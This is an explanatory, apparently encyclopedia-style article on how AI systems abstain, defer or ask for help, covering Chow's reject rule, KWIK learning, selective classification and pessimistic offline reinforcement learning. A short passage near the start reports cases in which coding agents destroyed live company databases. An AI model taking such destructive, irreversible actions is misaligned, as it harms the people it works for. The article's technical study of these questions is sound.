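# AI agents that recognize when to refrain or ask for help

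## What it means to refrain, defer or ask

In artificial intelligence, abstention means withholding an answer or action that a system could have produced. Research on it began in the 1950s with pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of guessing a label. It now extends to robots, weapons and software agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf. A coding agent, for instance, runs a large language model in a loop and lets it read files, write code and execute commands. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want, care about abstention because no system is good at everything, and one that reliably stopped when a task exceeded its abilities would be safer than one that kept guessing.

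### One instruction, four ways to hold back

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up the old database". The company has two old databases, an archive of past orders and a copy that somebody made for testing. "Clean up" might mean deleting a whole database, dropping the unused tables, or removing duplicate rows. The agent has permission to do any of these.

To **abstain** (or refrain) is to withhold an answer or action that the system could have given or taken. Here the agent might remove the obvious duplicates and leave every table in place. To **defer** is to pass a decision to someone else. The agent drafts the deletion, and the database administrator approves or rejects it. To **ask** is to request information or guidance and then make the decision oneself. The agent writes "do you mean the test copy?", gets a yes, and decides for itself what to delete and in what order.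 To **decline** is to abstain from a whole task and say so.

Deferring and asking both involve sending a message to a person, but only deferring hands over the decision. An agent that asks a question still decides what to do next, so it can get a good answer and still delete something it shouldn't.

The **default action** is what happens when the system abstains. In this case, the data stay unchanged while the agent waits for the administrator or for a reply. If nobody replies, the default becomes the outcome. Declining also leaves the data unchanged, but the developer knows at once that the job is still hers. A delivery robot's default might be to stop, and a weapon's might be to hold fire. Defaults are not always harmless. If the company must erase the archive by Friday to comply with a privacy law, leaving the database untouched is also a failure.

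Such accidents have happened. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the coding tool Cursor destroyed a company's database in nine seconds. Three months later, the Russian news story *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) described an agent running Claude Opus 5 that mistook a live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

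### Three kinds of doubt

The agent in the example is unsure about several things, and messaging the developer helps with some far more than others.

**Ambiguity of the request** is doubt about what the person wants, as distinct from doubt about the world. An agent can't learn which database a particular developer has in mind from any amount of training data. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of asking when the first Harry Potter film came out, where the answer depends on the country. It cites an earlier count that found ambiguities like this in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google searches. Asking the user is the natural remedy, but the paper notes that although users can usually say what task they mean, they may not have the missing fact either.

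**Model uncertainty** is doubt that more data could remove, because several explanations still fit what the system has seen. For example, if an agent finds no connections to the archive database in a day of logs, the database could be unused, or the payroll program could open it once a month. Both explanations fit the logs equally well. A longer log would show which is right. The developer might also know, if she remembers the payroll program, but checking the log is often better than asking her.

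**Chance** is randomness that remains even for someone who has the true explanation. If a backup disk has a one-in-500 probability of failing during the copy, nobody can say whether it will fail tonight. It is still useful to ask the developer whether she accepts the risk, but her answer only gives information about her preferences and doesn't change the odds.

Machine-learning researchers call model uncertainty "epistemic" and uncertainty from chance "aleatoric"; *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction. The two are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner that has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum under a definition that measures how much the remaining explanations disagree, but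 close to zero under one that counts them. In one comparison they cite, estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so software that reports both may well be reporting the same thing twice. The distinction hardly matters when an agent is deciding whether to hold back, since either kind is a reason for caution. It does matter when the agent is choosing between asking and quietly abstaining, because a question about chance only wastes the person's time.

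### Competence and confidence

A system's **domain of competence** is the set of situations in which tests have shown that it performs well enough. Outside that set, the system may still perform well, but nobody has evidence that it will. Systems usually end up outside it because of **distribution shift**, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. For example, an agent trained and tested on small, tidy databases might be used on a twenty-year-old system with tables named T0417 and T0418.

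*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that can abstain, lists the ordinary reasons a classifier may need to: no training set covers every situation, sensors break, conditions drift, and adversaries build inputs to mislead. It separates abstaining because a case is ambiguous from abstaining because it is novel. The distinction matters in practice because many classifiers learn only the boundary between categories. Their confidence is low near the boundary and high far from it, so it can be highest for a case unlike anything in the training data, where they have the least basis for acting. Detecting novelty requires a model of the inputs themselves, such as a measure of how many training examples lie close to the new case.

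**Calibration** is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated agent assigns a confidence of 0.9 to a set of actions, about nine in ten of them turn out well. This is an average over a particular collection of cases, and it may not hold for a different collection. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that setting a single confidence threshold for all cases assumes that confidence is equally trustworthy for all inputs. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents tend to be systematically overconfident. Calibration is also not enough by itself. A system that is right 80% of the time and reports 0.8 on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help identify the 20% of cases it should leave alone.

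### Chow's rule

How confident should a system be before it acts? The classic answer comes from C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition, in particular *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and it takes three lines of algebra. Let *p* be the probability that the action is right, *E* the cost of an error and *A* the cost of abstaining, and let a right action cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *E*, while abstaining costs *A*. Acting is at least as good when

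(1 − *p*) × *E* ≤ *A*, which is the same as *p* ≥ 1 − *A*/*E*.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule, which allows some mistakes to be worse than others. The classifier finds the answer with the lowest expected loss, then gives that answer if its expected loss is below the loss for abstaining and abstains if it is above. If the two are equal, either choice is optimal.

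If wrongly deleting a database has a loss of 100 and leaving it alone has a loss of 5, the agent should delete only when its confidence that deletion is correct is at least 1 − 5/100, or 0.95. At a confidence of 0.90, the expected loss from deleting is 10, twice the loss from leaving the database alone.

Now suppose the company's shop is down at three in the morning and the agent has to choose which of several backups to restore. A wrong choice still costs 100, but abstaining now costs 60 because the shop loses orders every hour it waits. The threshold depends only on the ratio *A*/*E*, so it falls to 0.40. If the likeliest backup has a probability of 0.45, restoring it has an expected cost of 55, and the agent should go ahead, even though the same probability would have been too low to justify the deletion. If the deletion would destroy records that nobody can recover, at a cost of 10,000,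 its threshold rises to 0.9995.

(The word "several" is doing some work in the outage example. With only two options, the better one has a probability of at least one half and an expected cost of at most 50, so an abstention priced at 60 would never pay. Hendrickx and colleagues give this as a general condition for two-way choices.)

Chow's rule is optimal when *p* is the true probability, but the survey warns against applying it directly to confidence scores estimated from data. An agent that reports 0.97 but is right only 85% of the time exceeds the 0.95 threshold, and its expected cost is 15 rather than the 3 implied by its reported confidence. However, the estimate only needs to fall on the same side of the threshold as the true probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an abstention that costs a fifth as much as an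 error, where the decision is the same whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96 because both are above 0.8.

Someone also has to decide how bad an abstention is compared with an error, which is difficult because errors and delays are often measured in different units. Franc and colleagues consider two ways to avoid this comparison. One is to cap the error rate and let the system answer as many cases as possible, and the other is to fix the share of cases it must answer and minimize the errors among them. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, in which the system abstains when the expected loss from answering is above a cut-off.

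### Coverage, and handing cases to people

**Coverage** is the fraction of cases on which the system acts. It is reported with the error rate on those cases, because neither number means much without the other. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) formally defines both. An agent that receives 1,000 requests, acts on 800 and gets 16 of those wrong has a coverage of 80% and an error rate of 2%. If it acted on only ten easy requests and got them all right, its error rate would be 0% but its coverage would be 1%.

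El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked how much coverage is left if the error rate must be zero. Their learner keeps every hypothesis that fits its training examples and answers only where all of them agree. It makes no errors if the true hypothesis is among those it started with (an assumption called realizability). With a finite list of hypotheses, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of cases it rejects shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. With an infinite list, there is no such guarantee in general. Even for classifiers that separate two categories with a straight line, their paper constructs a distribution of cases on which any learner that ensures zero error must reject everything. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learners are designed to provide a related guarantee.

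When a system abstains, the case often goes to a person. **Learning to defer** builds this into training. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, in which the predictor and the rule for handing cases over are learned together. In Chow's rule, the cost of abstaining then becomes the cost of the expert's time plus the expected cost of the expert's errors. If an error costs 100, a review costs 4 and the reviewer gets 3% of cases wrong, deferring costs 4 + 3 = 7, so the machine should act alone when its confidence is at least 0.93. However, the cost of review rises as the queue grows, and the expert's 3% error rate probably comes from ordinary cases, whereas a deferring system passes on the hard ones. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that cases from the rarer category went to the human disproportionately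 often.

### From single decisions to agents

Chow's rule treats each decision in isolation, but a coding agent makes hundreds in a row, and each one changes what it faces next. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own actions, has terms for describing such sequences. The **agent** is whatever acts. The **state** is everything about the current situation that affects what comes next, such as which tables exist and which programs are running. A **policy** is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The **reward** is a number that scores each step, perhaps +1 for removing a useless table and −100 for losing a useful one, and the agent's task is to maximize the total. **Regret** is how much less reward the agent collects than the best policy would have. If the best policy would have collected 500 over a month and the agent collected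 430, its regret is 70. An agent that never touches anything loses no useful tables, but its regret grows with every job left undone. The regret of an agent that wrecks the database on the first day also keeps growing, and nothing it learns later can restore the data.

When a task has several steps, the consequences of abstaining also depend on when the agent does it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of when language-model agents hold back, describes a request to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Agents cancelled first, then discovered that no suitable seat existed. Stopping at that point left the traveller with no flight, whereas stopping before the cancellation would have preserved the original booking.

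The alignment goal is a system that acts within its domain of competence and abstains outside it, early enough that the default action is still tolerable. A system can fail by acting when it should abstain or by stopping unnecessarily. Unnecessary stops annoy developers and can also make their review less careful, because a developer who has to approve the removal of every duplicate row will probably start approving without reading.

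A test that scores only one of these failures rewards systems for committing the other, so Liu and colleagues built theirs from 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, and an agent earns credit only if it acts on one and holds back on the other. They count a clarifying question as holding back, which is a looser usage than the definitions above. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random without looking at the task scores at most 25% on average. Among 17 models available in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 59.5% of pairs right, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. Gemini did better on tasks that called for action (90.5% against 76.5%), while Opus did better on those that called for restraint (79.0% against 65.4%).

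The models did not hold back more often when a mistake could do more harm. An agent following Chow's rule would, because it would need more confidence before sending a payment or deleting a file than before writing a summary. On tasks where they should have held back, the models correctly did so 58.5% of the time when acting would have changed something in the environment, and 61.8% of the time when they only had to report.

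## Learners that answer only when they know

El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error learner learns from a fixed batch of examples and then handles new cases from the same source. Agents seldom have such a stable source, and people who want to mislead them can choose some of what they see. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out a model of learning, called KWIK after the title, that assumes nothing about where the cases come from. A KWIK learner may reply "I don't know", but any answer it gives must be accurate.

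### The protocol

The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, *H*. Each hypothesis is a candidate rule that gives an output for every input.

1. The environment picks the true rule from *H* and keeps it hidden. The learner knows *H*, a tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ.
2. In each round the environment picks an input, and it may pick the most awkward one available.
3. The learner gives an answer or outputs "I don't know". If any answer is off by more than ε, the whole run counts as a failure. The probability of a failed run must not exceed δ.
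4. After an "I don't know", the learner observes the true output or a noisy version of it. After an answer, it observes nothing.
5. The number of "I don't know" replies over the run must not exceed a fixed limit. Ideally this limit grows only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe *H*.

Without the limit in step 5, the problem would be trivial, because a learner could always abstain and never be wrong. The realizability assumption is in step 1, where the environment has to pick its rule from the learner's list.

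When a learner says "I don't know," it both abstains and asks a question, because a person or the environment then supplies the right answer. The model assumes that a right answer is available and that waiting for it does no harm.

### A cheaper path that regression never tries

Li and colleagues motivate the model with a small navigation task. An agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal along one of three paths. The agent can see three numbers on each edge, and the cost of crossing the edge is a weighted sum of them. The weights are 1, 2 and 0, but the agent doesn't know them. An edge marked (1, 1, 1) therefore costs 3. Every path includes four such edges, so the paths differ only in their remaining edges.

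| Path | Remaining edges | True cost | Regression's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1) | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | (1, 0, 0) | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) | 14 | 14 |

(Li and colleagues give the bottom path's cost as 15 in one place and 14 in another. The weights give 14.)

Suppose the agent first takes the middle path because it has the fewest edges. It sees four edges that cost 3 and one that costs 1. An ordinary regression might then assign weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit all five observations perfectly. With those weights, the middle path has the lowest predicted cost, so the agent takes it again. The trip costs 13, as predicted, and the agent keeps taking the middle path forever.

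The KWIK learner works out which costs its observations determine. Since (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0), that edge must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. An edge marked (0, 0, 0) costs nothing, so the bottom path costs 14 and isn't worth trying. But no combination of the observed edges gives (0, 0, 1), so the learner has to reply "I don't know". The agent provisionally treats that edge as free, tries the top path and finds that the edge does cost nothing. It now has three independent observations, enough to solve for all three weights. In general, with *d* weights, such an agent takes a suboptimal path at most *d* times.

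In this task, the agent treats "I don't know" as a reason to explore. That is sensible when the worst outcome is an inefficient route, but an agent that assumed an untried deletion command was harmless until it learned otherwise could do serious damage. The KWIK guarantee concerns only what the learner knows, so the designer still has to decide whether the agent should explore the unknown or avoid it.

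### Counting the abstentions

The simplest general KWIK learner uses the **enumeration algorithm**, which applies El-Yaniv and Wiener's rule to one input at a time. It starts with a list of every hypothesis in *H* and answers whenever all the hypotheses still on the list agree. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", observes the correct answer and removes every hypothesis that predicted something else.

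With a finite *H* and no noise, the learner abstains at most |*H*| − 1 times, where |*H*| is the number of hypotheses. It abstains only when at least two hypotheses on the list disagree. They can't both match the true output, so every abstention removes at least one. The list starts with |*H*| entries and always keeps the true rule, which is never wrong, so there can be at most |*H*| − 1 removals. Every answer the learner gives is right, because the true rule is among the hypotheses that agreed on it.

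Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With 20 regulars, there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so a learner that predicts fights needs to abstain at most 379 times. A learner that memorized the result for each crowd could abstain 2²⁰ times, or about a million.

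With three regulars, Ann, Bob and Cy, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. One night only Ann and Bob come in. The two pairs with Cy as peacemaker imply a fight and the other four imply peace, so the learner abstains. A fight breaks out, which rules out those four. The learner still can't tell whether Ann or Bob started it, but it can now predict peace for any crowd that includes Cy.

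Noise makes this harder, because one surprising observation no longer refutes a hypothesis. The basic noisy case is a biased coin whose probability of heads the learner must state to within ε. It abstains while it watches a number of tosses, then reports the fraction that came up heads. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value, shows that

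(1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ)

tosses are enough. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 185. For ε = 0.01 it is about 18,400, because ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the data. Extra confidence is much cheaper. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 while keeping ε at 0.1 raises the number only to 415.

After its 185 tosses, the learner stops replying "I don't know", even though the next toss is still unpredictable. A KWIK learner abstains because of model uncertainty, never because of chance. Suppose heads means that a risky repair works and tails means that it destroys the data. The learner's task is complete once it reports a 60% chance of heads, but someone still has to apply Chow's rule, or a similar rule, to decide whether to attempt the repair.

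Larger learners can combine many coin learners. A learner can work out how an environment with *n* states and *m* actions behaves by using one coin learner for each combination of state, action and next state, which is essentially what reinforcement learners such as Rmax do. This takes *n*² × *m* coin learners, so even an environment with 100 states and 4 actions needs 40,000.

### The price of never guessing

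KWIK borrows from two older models. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, the learner first gets labelled examples and must then be accurate on new cases from the same distribution. In Nick Littlestone's mistake-bound model of 1987, an adversary picks the cases and the learner has to answer all of them, but it may make a limited number of mistakes. In KWIK, an adversary also picks the cases, but the learner may not make any mistakes.

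A KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same limit if it guesses whenever it would have abstained. Converting in the other direction can increase the limit exponentially. Li and colleagues give the example of conjunctions, which are rules that hold only when several conditions all hold. For example, deleting a table might be safe only if certain facts are true of it (nobody has read it for a year, a backup exists and so on), and the learner would have to discover which of *n* yes-or-no facts matter.

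A mistake-bound learner can start by assuming that all *n* facts matter and answer "unsafe" unless every one is true. Whenever "unsafe" turns out to be wrong, the facts that were false can't have mattered, so the learner drops them. Each mistake removes at least one fact, so the learner makes at most *n* mistakes. The limit is *n* + 1 if the rule may also require some facts to be false.

Against a KWIK learner, the adversary can group the facts into pairs and choose a rule that requires exactly one fact from each pair. It then presents only tables in which exactly one fact in each pair is true. There are 2^(*n*/2) such combinations, and only one is safe. Each "unsafe" answer rules out only that combination, so the learner has to keep abstaining until the safe one appears, which can take on the order of 2^(*n*/2) rounds. With 40 facts, that is about a million questions, compared with 40 mistakes.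 At ten seconds per question, a person would need four months to answer them all, working day and night.

The direction of those 40 mistakes matters, though. The mistake-bound learner only ever errs by calling a safe deletion unsafe. It never approves a harmful one, because its list always includes every fact that matters. If leaving a table in place costs little, 40 errors of this kind are far better than a million questions. KWIK is so expensive here because it treats both kinds of error as equally fatal. (The cautious learner does need someone to tell it afterwards that a deletion would have been fine. Otherwise it stays overcautious.)

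*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the special case in which a wrong answer has an infinite penalty and an abstention has a finite one. Under Chow's rule, these penalties raise the confidence threshold for answering to 1.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum showed in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) that a learner allowed a few mistakes can avoid most abstentions. With a million hypotheses, enumeration may need 999,999 abstentions. A learner allowed one mistake can instead follow the majority when fewer than 1,000 hypotheses disagree with it, and abstain otherwise. Each abstention removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses survive, and the learner can switch to enumeration, for a total of fewer than 2,000 abstentions. Adjusting the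 cut-off along the way reduces the total to about √(2|*H*|), or 1,414.

With *k* mistakes allowed, the limit is (*k* + 1) × |*H*|^(1/(*k*+1)), or 300 for two mistakes and about 126 for three. The arithmetic is the same as in the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can be dropped without breaking, given only a few eggs.

This trade-off is worthwhile if mistakes are bad but bearable. However, the learner can't ensure that its mistakes are harmless. It makes mistakes when only a small minority of hypotheses is right, and that minority may be the only hypotheses predicting that an action will destroy the database.

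### Ordinary cases with hostile ones mixed in

For some very simple rules, the KWIK adversary makes learning impossible. Suppose a machine is safe below some unknown temperature. The adversary can always ask about a temperature between the highest one known to be safe and the lowest one known to be unsafe. The gap narrows but never closes, so the adversary can make the learner abstain any number of times.

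Most real streams of cases aren't that hostile. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proposes a model in which ordinary cases come from a fixed distribution and an adversary can insert any number of its own. The learner can't tell which cases were inserted. It is penalized for every wrong answer and for abstaining on ordinary cases, but not for abstaining on inserted ones. Unlike KWIK, the model allows some mistakes.

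The difficulty of learning then depends on the **VC dimension** of the hypotheses, *d*, which is the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible way. For the temperature rule, *d* is 1, because no threshold makes a higher temperature safe and a lower one unsafe. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary cases, Goel and colleagues' algorithm has a total error on the order of *d*² log *T* over *T* rounds.

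In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (November 2026) reduced the number of mistakes to the order of *d* log *T*. For any positive β the designer chooses, their learner makes at most *d* × ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes and, on average, at most 2*T*/β wrongful abstentions. With *d* = 10, a million rounds (*T*) and β = 1,000,000, it makes at most 480 mistakes and, on average, at most two wrongful abstentions, however many hostile cases the adversary inserts.

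The method resembles the one for the egg puzzle. For each case, the learner calculates how much disagreement would remain among its hypotheses if the answer were yes, and how much if it were no. If both amounts are large, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more disagreement. If that answer is wrong, the disagreement shrinks by a constant factor, so mistakes can't happen very often.

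*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) removed the demanding requirement that the learner know the distribution of ordinary cases in advance. Its result covers every class with a finite VC dimension, provided the adversary fixes its insertions beforehand, and its learner's errors grow roughly as *T*^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(*dT*) and proved that no learner can improve the tradeoff between mistakes and wrongful abstentions by more than a constant factor. In the example above, ignoring constants, that is about 3,000 mistakes and as many wrongful abstentions, so not knowing the distribution makes performance considerably worse. If the adversary reacts to the learner's behaviour, the guarantees cover only classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers.

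These are strong results, but the 480 mistakes can fall on any of the cases. In Blanchard and colleagues' motivating example, a processor guesses which branch of a program will run next, and a wrong guess only wastes some computation. The results also assume that the adversary may choose strange cases but can't falsify their labels, whereas an agent reading a malicious web page can't count on getting truthful information.

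### The tank classifier

Alignment researchers were drawn to KWIK because they wanted a guarantee that after some period a system makes no significant mistakes, which is stronger than a low error rate. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, lists eight research problems for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper cites KWIK as a precedent for this kind of guarantee.

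The first problem on Taylor and colleagues' list was **inductive ambiguity identification**, or how to train a system to notice when its training data fall well short of determining the right answer to a new case, and to consult a person when that happens. They illustrate it with an old story, which may not be true, about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so it had learned to measure brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them about a similar case from his own laboratory, where a classifier identified insects on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy by the size of the air bubbles, which depended on the day someone had made the slide.

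A KWIK learner with two hypotheses, "the label depends on the tank" and "the label depends on the brightness", would handle this correctly. Both hypotheses give the same labels for all the training photographs, but different labels for an American tank in sunshine. The learner would abstain when it saw such a tank, and a single label from a person would remove the brightness hypothesis.

Jessica Taylor raised two objections to this solution in a talk that became MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017). First, the universe is bigger than any system's set of hypotheses, so the exact truth won't be among them (the realizability problem). Second, the method works only for very simple classes of hypotheses, such as a small finite set or linear rules with few dimensions.

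### When the truth is not on the list

An example from Li and colleagues, meant to show how to combine learners, also shows what happens without realizability. One learner assumes that the output is the input's distance from an unknown point. Another assumes that the outputs lie on a straight line. In the training data, input 2 gives 2 and input 8 gives 4, which leaves the distance learner with only the point 4 and the line learner with only a line of slope 1/3. For input 1, the distance learner predicts 3 and the line learner predicts 5/3. The line learner is wrong because its class never contained the true function, but on its own it would have answered 5/3 rather than abstain. When the two learners are combined, their disagreement triggers an abstention, and the true output, 3, then reveals the line learner's error.

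Li and colleagues' definition of KWIK requires the limit on abstentions to hold even if the true rule is outside *H*, though the answers may then be inaccurate. Because the learner observes the truth only after abstaining, an enumeration learner with one hypothesis left stops abstaining, gets no further evidence, and cannot detect that the hypothesis is wrong.

In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relaxed the assumption that the best hypothesis is exactly right, allowing it to be somewhat wrong. They showed that such a learner can still support efficient reinforcement learning, but that it can learn much more slowly, even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels a person must supply may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules. *Online Selective Classification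 with Limited Feedback* (2021) instead compares the learner with competitors that may also abstain. The learner can then keep abstaining on some cases indefinitely, whereas a KWIK learner must eventually stop.

Taylor's own reply was to replace realizability with a **grain of truth**. Let *Q* be the system's probability distribution over all the ways of labelling the inputs, and let *P* be the unknown correct distribution. The assumption is that for every labelling *f*,

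*Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k*

for some number *k*. This means that the system's beliefs are a mixture in which the correct distribution has a weight of at least 1/*k*. The rest can be nonsense. If the system starts with equal belief in each of |*H*| hypotheses and one of them is exactly right, the assumption holds with *k* = |*H*|, so it includes the enumeration learner's situation as a special case.

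It follows that the true probability of any event is at most *k* times the system's estimate. If *k* = 100, an accident that the system gives a one-in-a-million chance has a true probability of at most one in 10,000. A designer who knew *k* could therefore make the system abstain until its estimate of the risk was at most 1/*k* of the acceptable level. But the assumption doesn't provide a way to find *k*, and no *k* is large enough if the system gives the true labelling zero probability. Taylor reported only early results, which suggested that a system could do fairly well while avoiding catastrophes in some settings, including supervised learning from a stream of examples.

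### Which ambiguities deserve a question

Adding hypotheses until the truth is bound to be among them would satisfy realizability, but it makes the learner abstain more. The tank photographs also fit hypotheses about the time of day, the camera, the length of the shadows and the colour of the pixel in the bottom left corner, and any two of these hypotheses would label some future photograph differently. If *H* contains every possible way of labelling the images, then any image the learner hasn't seen is Soviet under some surviving hypotheses and American under others, so the learner has to abstain on every new image. There are about 10³⁰ possible images even if each has only 100 black-and-white pixels.

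A list of hypotheses long enough to include the truth produces more questions than anyone can answer, and shortening it enough to keep the questions few probably leaves the truth out. The learner needs some sense of which ambiguities matter. A person would take the brightness hypothesis seriously and ignore the one about the corner pixel, but under KWIK either one can force the learner to abstain.

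Letting the learner choose its own questions doesn't solve this either. According to *reliable prediction*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, learners that pick the most ambiguous cases may ask people "weird" questions instead of informative ones. A tank classifier might generate blank grey images of intermediate brightness and ask which side each belongs to. The answers would locate the boundary between light and dark very precisely, but they wouldn't test whether the classifier should be sorting by brightness at all. The page suggests drawing questions only from a realistic model of the cases that come up. That would get rid of the grey images, but the learner would still be asking about one photograph at a time, while a person who looked at the two stacks of photographs would more likely ask whether to sort by tanks or by weather.

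## Reinforcement learners that avoid what they have not learned

An agent that can tell what it doesn't know can either explore it, as Li and colleagues' path-finding agent did, or avoid it. Reinforcement learning has well-developed methods for both.

### Seeking the unknown or staying away

*R-max* (2002), by Brafman and Tennenholtz, introduced Rmax, a classic algorithm for seeking out the unknown. The agent starts by labeling every combination of a state and an action as unknown. It assumes that an unknown combination gives the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that keeps giving it. Then it plans the best course through this partly imaginary world and follows it. Once the agent has tried a combination often enough, it relabels the combination as known and replaces the assumption with what it observed.

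The plan either earns close to the best possible reward in the real world or has a good chance of taking the agent somewhere unknown. Because the number of combinations of state and action is finite, the agent eventually runs out of unknown ones to explore. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that the agent will probably get close to the best achievable average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

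In their proof, "often enough" means about 64 billion tries of each combination when there are ten states, a planning horizon of ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.1. An agent needs far fewer tries in practice than such proofs require, but even two are too many if the action is deleting a live database. Brafman and Tennenholtz say their results are mainly interesting for worlds in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

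A cautious agent can use the same labels but assume the opposite, that unknown combinations are bad. Which assumption is better depends largely on whether the agent can recover from a mistake. Suppose a routine maintenance method is worth 0.6 a day, and an untried method is worth either 1 or 0 a day with equal probability. If the agent can switch back, then on the first day of trying the new method it gets 0.1 less on average than the routine would give. After that it gets 0.8 a day on average, because it keeps the new method if it works and returns to the routine if it doesn't. But if a bad result is permanent, trying the new method gives an average of 0.5 a day forever, which is worse than the routine.

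An agent therefore has reason to explore when mistakes are reversible and it will have time to use what it learns, and to avoid what it hasn't learned when mistakes are permanent or it can't learn from them. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent exploring at random has to visit a disastrous state before it can label it disastrous. Their example is a helicopter, which can't recover by itself after a crash.

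In the maintenance example, expected value gives the right answer in both cases because the agent knows the odds. An agent facing something new usually doesn't know them. One response is **pessimism**, in which the agent chooses the action whose worst plausible outcome is best.

### Learning from a fixed record

Pessimism became popular in **offline reinforcement learning**, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as the logs of human operators, and can't try anything out during training. An optimistic guess therefore goes uncorrected until the agent is in use.

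Such agents tend to overrate the unfamiliar even when they are not designed to be optimistic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a learned model can be wrong "in the direction the policy wants", because the agent searches for whatever the model rates most highly. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 5, and the agent's estimates are off by up to 2 in either direction. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which will probably be more than 6.

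Two methods from 2020 became the standard remedies. In *MOReL* (2020), Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues built a pessimistic version of the learned model:

1. The agent uses the records to learn a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. It labels a combination as known if it can guarantee that the predicted probabilities are within a small distance α of the true ones, and as unknown otherwise.
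3. It alters the model so that every unknown action leads to a state named HALT, which carries a large penalty and has no exit.
4. It looks for the best policy in the altered model.

The agent can't verify the guarantee in step 2 directly, so in practice the software trains several neural networks on the same records (an **ensemble**) and labels a combination unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold. Kidambi and colleagues note that Rmax had also divided the world into known and unknown parts, but not to encourage pessimism.

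They proved that a policy can't do much worse in the real world than in the altered model. Let γ be the discount factor, which is the value now of one unit of reward a step later, and let *R* be the largest reward per step. If the agent knows the starting conditions, the shortfall is at most

2γ*R*α/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, *R* = 1 and α = 0.001, this comes to 19.8, while the highest possible total is 100. Errors of a tenth of a percentage point in each prediction can therefore add up to a large loss over a long plan.

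Avoiding the unknown can also cause a loss, which depends on when the best policy would first do something unknown. With the same numbers and ignoring the other errors, this loss is at most 200 × 0.99^*T*, where *T* is the step at which that happens. The limit is about 1.3 if *T* is 500 and about 73 if *T* is 100. Pessimism therefore causes almost no loss when the records cover the best behaviour, but it can cause a very large one when they don't.

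**Conservative Q-learning**, introduced by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, doesn't need a model of the environment or a sharp line between known and unknown. A Q-value is the total future reward that the agent predicts for taking an action in a given state. The method adds a penalty during training that lowers the Q-values of actions the agent favours and raises those of actions in the records. For a single update, the adjusted value is

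ordinary estimate − λ × (*p*/*d* − 1),

where *p* is how often the agent's policy chooses the action, *d* is how often it appears in the records for that state, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

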